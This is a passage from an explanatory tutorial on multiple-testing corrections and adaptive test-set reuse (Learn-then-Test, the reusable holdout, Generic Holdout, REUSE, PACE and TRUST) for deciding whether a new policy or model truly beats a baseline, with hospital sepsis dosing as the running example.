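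### Testing in a preset order

A team can avoid dividing the error budget if it decides the order of testing in advance. It tests each checkpoint at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can then deploy any checkpoint that passed.

A false pass can occur only if the team passes the first checkpoint in the order that is no better than the baseline. If that checkpoint fails, testing stops and no later checkpoint can pass. The chance that it passes is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows that the total error rate is exactly this chance, so the correlation between the checkpoints doesn't matter.

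Any preset order gives a valid error rate, but a poor one makes the method useless. In training order, the barely trained checkpoint after 10,000 updates would come first, fail, and end the testing. It is better to start with the last checkpoint and work backwards, or to rank the checkpoints on training patients set aside for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) specifies that the order must be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Ranking the checkpoints by their estimates on the test split would bring back the full uncorrected error rate, because the checkpoint with the highest estimate would always go first, even if that estimate was high by chance.

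If the first checkpoint fails, the team deploys nothing, however good the others are. Preset-order testing therefore has the same chance of deploying something as the single final test from the previous section. But it may give the team several policies to choose from, without increasing the chance of error.

To depend less on one checkpoint, the team can start from several places in the order, divide the 5% among them, and move along the list from each until a checkpoint fails. With three starting points, each test runs at 1.67% and subtracts 2.13 standard errors. In the *Learn then Test* experiments, testing in a preset order from one or several starting points found many more acceptable settings than Bonferroni did. Those settings came from a grid of parameter values, where neighbours tend to perform alike and a good order is easier to guess. Neighbouring checkpoints from a smooth training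 run may also perform alike, but if performance jumps up and down, the sequence would often end early.

### Nominating a few candidates

How many checkpoints a team should test depends on how well the training data can pick out the good ones. Suppose one of the 30 checkpoints is truly three standard errors better than the baseline and the others are too poor to pass. Ranking them on spare training patients puts the good one first 60% of the time and in the top three 90% of the time. The table gives the good checkpoint's chance of passing under different plans, all with a total error rate of at most about 5%.

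| Plan | Standard errors subtracted | Chance that the good checkpoint passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate one | 1.645 | 55% |
| Nominate three, with Bonferroni | 2.13 | 73% |
| Test all 30, with Bonferroni | 2.94 | 53% |
| Test all 30, with the joint bootstrap at a correlation of 0.9 | 2.23 | 78% |
| Divide the split into 30, with Bonferroni | 2.94, each 5.5 times as large | under 1% |

Nominating three succeeds much more often than nominating one because the ranking is unreliable. If the ranking put the good checkpoint first 90% of the time, a single nomination would succeed 82% of the time and be the best plan in the table. The joint bootstrap does well here without any ranking, but at a correlation of 0.5 its chance of success falls to 60%. It is also the only plan in the table that can't use an exact bound.

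Ranking the checkpoints uses patient records that could otherwise go to training, but it doesn't shrink the test split. A hospital with few records may prefer to nominate the final checkpoint and perhaps two earlier ones, which requires no ranking data.

### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a general version of this approach for choosing a system's settings after training. Farzaneh and Simeone apply it to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses, such as the confidence a system must have before it acts without a human. For each setting λ, the null hypothesis is that the risk R(λ), the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a limit α. With n test examples and an observed average loss R̂ below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

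p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

If R̂ is α or higher, p is 1. The method then applies a Bonferroni or Holm correction to the p-values, or tests the settings in a preset order. The team may choose any passing setting to deploy, for any reason, because with probability at least 1−δ every passing setting is within the limit.

To apply this to policies, the team can rescale returns to between 0 and 1 and define the loss as 1 minus the return, so α is 1 minus the baseline. Importance-weighted returns can span a much larger range, which makes Hoeffding's inequality very loose, but the method works with any valid p-value.

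Farzaneh and Simeone compared Learn-then-Test with choosing the setting that had the lowest observed loss. In one experiment, they had 12 versions of a program that recognises clothing in pictures, and they wanted an error rate of at most 20%. They allowed at most a 20% chance of selecting a version that exceeded this limit. Over 100 random splits, the version with the lowest observed loss exceeded the limit 53% of the time, and the one selected by Learn-then-Test did so 3% of the time.

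The Hoeffding p-value falls as the observed loss falls, so the version with the lowest loss always has the smallest p-value. In this experiment the team also picked the lowest loss among the versions that passed. Learn-then-Test therefore chooses the same version as the simple method whenever it chooses one at all, and its lower failure rate must come from splits on which it chose nothing. Similarly, when checkpoints' estimates have equal standard errors, a Bonferroni correction keeps the checkpoint with the best estimate in first place and changes only how much evidence the team requires before deploying it.

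In another experiment, Farzaneh and Simeone tested 256 settings of a program that allocates capacity on a mobile network, with a limit of 10 milliseconds on the average delay. The simple choice exceeded the limit in 66 of the 100 splits, and Learn-then-Test never did. They had allowed failures in up to 20% of splits, so zero failures suggest that the test was stricter than necessary. That isn't surprising, because the test used Hoeffding's inequality and corrected for 256 settings, many of which probably behave alike.

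### Why controlling the false discovery rate isn't enough

All these methods limit the chance of even one false pass. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, which is the average share of bad candidates among those that pass. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kδ/K and passes the k candidates with the smallest p-values. When many candidates pass, this cutoff is far above Bonferroni's δ/K.

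A low false discovery rate doesn't guarantee a low risk of error for the one policy that a team deploys. Suppose 20 of 30 checkpoints are so good that they always pass, and the other ten equal the baseline. Each of those ten is then tested at a level of about 21 × 0.05/30 = 3.5%. If the tests are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the ten passes. The false discovery rate is still only 1.7%, because when one of the ten passes, it is usually one of 21 checkpoints that pass.

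Whether this leads to a false deployment depends on how the team chooses among the checkpoints that passed. Picking the checkpoint with the highest lower bound would be fairly safe here, because the 20 good checkpoints are so far ahead. But a hospital might pick the policy that stays closest to its doctors' habits, and a policy that acts almost as the doctors do will have almost the same value as theirs. The hospital could then make a false deployment up to 30% of the time.

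The procedure's guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. To allow for any dependence between them, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 4 for 30 checkpoints. If only one checkpoint is good, it then has to pass at 0.04%, which is stricter than Bonferroni's 0.17%.

The false discovery rate is better suited to making a shortlist. A team that will test 20 checkpoints further in a simulator can tolerate one or two bad ones among them.

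## What if later candidates were shaped by earlier test results?

The corrections in the previous section all need a list of checkpoints fixed before the team looked at the test patients. Farzaneh and Simeone also take the set of candidates as given. A team that retunes its training after seeing the test curves has no such list, so dividing δ by the number of tests gives too little protection, because the risk also depends on how much the team learned from each result.

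### Thirty useless changes, one convincing policy

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, show how this goes wrong in a dataset of pure noise. Each of its n records has d measurements and an outcome, all independent of one another, so no measurement predicts the outcome. An analyst tests each measurement for a correlation with the outcome. By chance, each correlation cᵢ comes out slightly above or below zero, typically by about 1/√n, and none is large enough to pass. The analyst then adds the measurements together, flipping the sign of every one whose correlation was negative, and tests the sum. All the chance correlations now point the same way. After scaling, the sum's correlation with the outcome is

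(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_d|) / √d.

The sum's estimated value on the test split grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of measurements and n is the sample size, while its standard error stays at about 1/√n. With enough measurements, the sum passes the test even when the significance level is corrected for d + 1 tests, although it is worthless on new data.

A developer of hospital dosing policies can make the same mistake. Suppose the developer tests 30 small changes to the doctors' habits, each for a different group of patients, and none of them affects survival. With a Bonferroni correction for 31 tests, a change has to score 2.95 standard errors above the doctors to pass, and most likely all 30 fail. The developer then uses the scores to build a 31st candidate, which includes every change that scored above zero and the reverse of every change that scored below it. On average,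 its estimated gain is 0.8 × √30 = 4.4 standard errors, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. It therefore passes more than 99% of the time, even though its true gain is zero and the correction accounted for all 31 tests.

If the developer can only keep or drop changes, not reverse them, the false policy still passes a little over half the time. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that testing each candidate on a different random subset of the same data doesn't prevent the problem either. They think an honest but careless scientist could easily make this mistake.

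### Hiding the scores

One remedy is to tell the developers less about the test results. Dwork and co-authors proposed a way to do this in 2015, called the reusable holdout ("holdout" is another word for a test split). As Nakkiran and Błasiok describe it, the method compares a candidate's results on the training data and the test data. If the two are similar, the developer gets the training result, which reveals very little about the test data. If they are far apart, the candidate has probably overfitted the training data, and the developer gets the test result with random noise added, so only overfitted candidates use up the test split.

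Suppose, in a simplified version of the 30 changes, that every score comes with added noise twice as large as its standard error. The developer then often misjudges whether luck helped or hurt a change's score, and the combined policy's apparent gain falls from 4.4 standard errors to about 2. Trying 150 changes instead of 30 brings the apparent gain back to 4.4, so noise slows the overfitting without stopping it. According to Nakkiran and Błasiok, the number of overfitted candidates the reusable holdout can handle is roughly the square of the number of test examples. Noise that large also makes it harder to tell whether a policy is any good, which is a serious drawback when the test split is already small.

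Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, also from 2015, for machine learning competitions, where thousands of entries may compete on one test set. It releases a new score only when an entry is significantly better than the best one so far. Each of the 30 useless changes would probably fail to meet that standard, so the developer would learn hardly any of their signs.

An even stricter rule is to answer only yes or no, but the choice of question matters. If the developer asks whether a change scored above the doctors, the answer reveals its sign, which is all the 31st candidate needs. If the developer asks whether the change passed a strict test, the answer for a useless change is almost always no, whatever its sign.

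### Pass or fail only

Nakkiran and Błasiok's own method, the Generic Holdout, lets developers use the training data however they like and propose each candidate after seeing all the earlier verdicts. They learn only whether each candidate passed, never its estimate, bound or p-value.

If the team also stops at the first pass, letting earlier results shape later candidates requires no larger correction than a fixed list would. The team tests each new candidate only if all the earlier ones failed. The developers could in principle have written the whole list beforehand by assuming that each candidate would fail and working out what they would try next. Nobody would do this in practice, since each candidate might take weeks to train, but such a list exists and doesn't depend on the test patients. Bonferroni's correction is therefore valid, and 30 tests at about 0.17% each keep the total error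 rate at or below 5%.

A team that continues after a pass needs stricter tests, because its next candidate may depend on which one passed. If it runs at most s tests, each at level p, and stops after k passes, the chance of any false pass is at most

sᵏ × p.

With 30 tests and a total error rate of 5%, the lower bound must be 2.94 standard errors below the estimate if testing stops at the first pass. Allowing two passes raises the gap to 3.87 standard errors, and allowing three raises it to 4.63.

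This changes the advice for a hospital that wants one new policy and doesn't know how many attempts it will need. The earlier plan of running test i at level δ/(i(i+1)) required new patients for every test. If each test reveals only pass or fail, and the hospital stops at the first pass, it can run the whole series on the same patients. Each test must still be stricter than the one before.

Keeping the answers that short is difficult. Radi's curves, for example, show an estimate and a bound at 30 checkpoints for each of three estimators, so anyone who has seen them has learned far more than they would from 30 verdicts. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could hold the test data and return only verdicts to researchers. A hospital could give the same job to a statistician outside the development team. If the team also wants to know how good the successful policy is, Nakkiran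 and Błasiok recommend setting aside another small split to measure it.

### Counting every possible history

Some teams want to keep improving a system over many rounds with the same test set. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for this case. In each round, a developer (a language model in their experiments) proposes K candidates, where K here is the number per round, not the total. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on a fixed test set, then either replaces the current system with one of them or rejects them all. It reports to the developer only which candidate was chosen, if any.

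The comparison is a paired sign test. Let n₊ be the number of test items that the candidate gets right and the current system gets wrong, and n₋ the number where the reverse is true. REUSE ignores all other items. If the candidate is no better, it is right in each of the M = n₊ + n₋ disagreements with probability at most 1/2, so the p-value is the chance of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. If the candidate is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, the p-value is 2.8%. If it is right in 67, the p-value is 0.04%.

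To set the level of each test, REUSE counts the histories that could have led to it. Before round t, with p promotions so far, there are C(t−1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and Kᵖ ways to choose the winners. In round 3 after one promotion, with eight candidates a round, that makes 2 × 8 = 16 possible histories. Each leads to eight new candidates, so 128 different candidates could be under test. The developer's training data and earlier verdicts determine which of them actually appear, but all 128 are fixed before anyone looks at the test set. REUSE applies a correction to the whole collection, with the error budget

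δₜ,ₚ = α × wₜ × vₚ / (C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

for each candidate. Here α is the total error rate, wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) is the share for round t, and vₚ = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) is the share for p earlier promotions. Multiplying δₜ,ₚ by the number of candidates that could appear leaves α × wₜ × vₚ, and these amounts add up to at most α over all rounds and promotions. With probability at least 1−α, every promotion in the whole run is therefore a real improvement.

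The shares wₜ give half of the budget to the first round and 91% to the first ten. Rounds 101 to 200 together get about 0.5%. REUSE spends half of each candidate's budget on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain, so the table below shows the levels δₜ,ₚ/2, for α = 0.05.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories, K = 8 | Error allowed in the test, K = 8 | Standard errors needed, K = 8 | Standard errors needed, K = 1 |
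|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,280 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 1 in 66 million | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 70,000 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 3 | 9.4 million | 1 in 150 trillion | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 660 million | 1 in 170 quadrillion | 8.6 | 7.5 |

Suppose a candidate and the current system disagree on 200 of 2,000 test items. Under REUSE, the candidate needs an observed gain of about 2.2 percentage points to pass in round 1, and 5.4 points in round 50 after three promotions. An even Bonferroni split over 200 rounds of eight candidates would require 4.0 standard errors, or 2.8 points, in every round. With eight candidates a round, REUSE is more lenient than the even split only in the first six rounds, and only until its first promotion.

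Promotions raise the standard so steeply because each one reveals something about the test set. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing a developer who sees only whether each candidate passes. The developer combines a small real improvement with a random change, choosing their sizes so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to raise the score on that test set. Each promotion therefore identifies another lucky change. The developer then submits all the lucky changes together, without any new improvement, and this candidate passes too. The attack defeats any rule of a certain type whose threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions. REUSE's threshold rises at about the minimum rate. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't establish the same minimum for tests where every item is marked right or wrong.

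### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues ran REUSE in the forest-cover experiment described earlier, again calling a promotion false if it brought no improvement on the 50,000 separate examples. The first four columns of results are for a test set of 2,000 examples.

| Procedure | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, points | Gain overstated by | True gain with 10,000 examples |
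|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 7.19 |
| Each test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 7.23 |
| Even Bonferroni split | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 7.19 |

When the highest-scoring candidate was promoted, about 19% of promotions were false. REUSE and Bonferroni both avoided false promotions, but REUSE achieved almost the same gain as choosing the highest score, while Bonferroni achieved only a third as much. With 10,000 examples, Bonferroni's gain was nearly as large as REUSE's.

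The comparison overstates the benefit of REUSE's budget formula. In these runs REUSE first screened the proposals on 20,000 development examples and sent a single candidate to the test set only when it looked clearly better. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the test set only about four times per run. The formula then applies with K = 1, and all of the first four tests are easier to pass than Bonferroni's. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate in every round, which with 2,000 examples made 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than Bonferroni's 1.3. Much of the 7.02 points therefore came from the screening, which saved the easier early tests for good candidates.

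The sign test was still necessary. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker screen, which used only 500 development examples and let through any candidate that looked even slightly better. REUSE rejected all nine bad candidates that reached its test. When Sun and colleagues instead promoted every candidate that passed the screen, without testing it, five of the ten runs included a false promotion.

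The contribution of the protection against adaptive dependence is less clear. The Bonferroni version also had no false promotions, even though it showed its developer all the scores and made no allowance for what the developer learned from them. The guarantee that REUSE keeps its error rate below 5% rests on the proof. Thirty runs are too few to confirm it in practice, because a procedure with a true error rate of 5% per run would have about a 21% chance of completing them all without an error.

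The evidence comes from one preprint and one classification task. The labels "true" and "false" are also estimates. If two programs disagree on 5% of examples, the gain measured on 50,000 examples has a standard error of 0.1 points, so a few of the 75 false promotions may have been tiny improvements. REUSE's record of no false promotions is less doubtful, because even its smallest promotion with 2,000 test examples gained 1.2 points.

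A hospital couldn't use the sign test as it stands, because the test requires both systems' results on the same item and a patient's record shows only what happened after the doctors' treatment. The team could use the same budget with any other valid test, such as an exact bound on the difference between two weighted returns. The bootstrap is an even poorer choice here than with Bonferroni. In round 4, after three promotions and with eight candidates a round, a team would need about 6.5 billion resamples for 100 of them to fall below the bound.

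### How large is the winner's gain?

Passing a test shows that a candidate is better, but not by how much, and the estimate for the winning candidate tends to be too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this overestimate, known as the winner's curse, for language models on adaptively reused benchmarks.

REUSE provides a lower bound on the total gain instead of a corrected estimate. One version adds up a separate lower bound for each promotion. With 2,000 examples, it guaranteed 0.92 points on average, when the true gain was 7.02. The other compares the final system directly with the original one, using its own error budget, and guaranteed 3.10 points. This bound is higher because it subtracts one safety margin for the whole run instead of one for every promotion. With 10,000 examples, the direct comparison guaranteed 5.33 of the 7.19 points. Neither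 bound exceeded the measured gain in any of the 60 runs. The developer must not see either bound until the search is over, because the bounds reveal more than a verdict does.

### Guarantees for one test or for the whole run

Other recent methods address the same situation but give different guarantees. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each proposed change to an AI system with the kind of betting method described earlier. The gambler stakes half their money on the new version at every test question where the old and new versions' results differ. PACE accepts the change once the gambler has 20 times the starting money, which takes at least eight wins. A change that brings no improvement has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

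That 5% applies to each candidate separately. If PACE tested 100 useless candidates, it could accept five on average. The proof also assumes that a useless candidate is no more likely to win than to lose each disagreement. A candidate shaped by earlier results on the same questions may win most of the disagreements on those questions without being better on new ones. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover a whole run and treats the effect of reusing questions as something to test experimentally.

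Those experiments were small, with 40 reused questions and three to five runs per setting. When no real improvement was available, accepting every higher score led to 13 to 21 changes per run on school mathematics problems, and 72–100% of those changes were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE made less than one change per run and stayed close to its starting accuracy. The rule in the second row of the forest-cover table is similar to PACE. With 2,000 examples, 4 of its 30 runs included a false promotion, a higher rate than a hospital would want.

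Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the error for a whole run. Their method is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, but it replaces the proof with a statistical test. The developers freeze a candidate, reserve part of the error budget, and only then collect new data to compare the candidate with the current system. As in the earlier plan for spending an error budget on fresh data, they may use every previous result. Failed and interrupted tests also count against the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and co-authors (2021) with an earlier version of this idea, which tested medical prediction models on data that arrived after each model was ready.

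Wu and colleagues show that drawing fresh random samples from old test patients, instead of collecting new data, gives a valid test only of how a candidate performs on that fixed pool. A dosing policy that happens to suit those 5,800 patients would pass, but the result might be wrong for everyone else. For the same reason, more bootstrap resamples can't repair a test split that has already influenced the policy.

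*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a method that lets a team reuse test items and raises the standard to compensate. It rescales the difference between two systems so that 0.5 means no difference, then raises the threshold above 0.5 by β times the probability that an item has appeared in an earlier test. If β is 0.05 and every item has been used before, a candidate has to be ahead by more than ten percentage points before the evidence counts in its favour. In experiments with two language models on three benchmarks, 2.8% of accepted changes were harmful, compared with 46% when the highest-scoring candidate was accepted.

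Gao and colleagues assume that reuse inflates a bad candidate's average result by no more than β. TRUST's guarantee depends on this assumption, which a team can't check on the test data it has reused. The method also controls only a version of the false discovery rate, which isn't enough for a hospital about to deploy one policy.

### Why reuse often does little harm

The example with 30 useless changes is close to a worst case. On real benchmarks the damage is often much smaller. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Recht and co-authors' 2019 study of ImageNet and Roelofs and co-authors' 2019 meta-analysis of overfitting. One explanation is the similarity between competing models that Mania and colleagues measured.

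Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer another explanation, that successful strategies in machine learning are simple enough to describe in very few words. They had an AI agent search for good models using a reused validation set. A second agent, given only the training data and an extremely short description of the winning strategy, then tried to match its performance. They also tested a search in which the first agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. When they deliberately made the search overfit, the short descriptions no longer reproduced the results. They take these findings as support for their explanation.

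Short descriptions matter because there are few of them. A strategy that takes 100 yes-or-no choices to describe is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰ strategies. Bonferroni's correction for all of them requires a gap of 11.7 standard errors, and a gap that large is enough however the developers found their strategy. The same count applies to a developer who has received 100 yes-or-no answers, whatever the questions were. If the developer knew beforehand that exactly two of the answers would be passes and the rest failures, only 4,950 sequences of answers would be possible, which is why a developer learns so little from a long series of failures.

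### Small test splits with large weights

On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 11.7 standard errors are about 2.2 percentage points, so a model that beats its rivals by more than that must really be better. On the sepsis test split, with an effective sample size of 400, 11.7 standard errors are almost 17 points. Only 9% of the patients died, so even a policy that saved everyone would improve survival by just 9 points. Strategies for treating sepsis may be just as simple as those for recognising images, but on a split this small, the guarantee that comes from simplicity is too loose to be useful.

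The experiments on smaller test sets support the same conclusion, though they differ in more than size. With 2,000 examples, Sun and colleagues' highest-score search overstated its final gain only slightly, but it had large real improvements to find. ZayxShawn's experiment had only 40 questions, and in one setting where there were no real improvements to find, most of the accepted changes were false. A hospital whose doctors already treat sepsis well may be closer to the second situation.

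None of these studies evaluated policies from logged data, where importance weights create another way to overfit. A dosing policy can change how much each patient's stay counts towards the estimate, as in the earlier example of a stay with 17 decisions, whereas an image classifier can only change whether each image is counted as right or wrong. A developer who can see the test scores may therefore raise the estimate by moving the policy towards the treatments given to patients who happened to survive, whether or not those treatments helped them. Methods that keep the policy close to what doctors usually do, such as BCQ, limit this drift, but nobody has measured by how much. A team that has already tuned its policy on the test scores should treat those patients as training data and find new ones for the final test.
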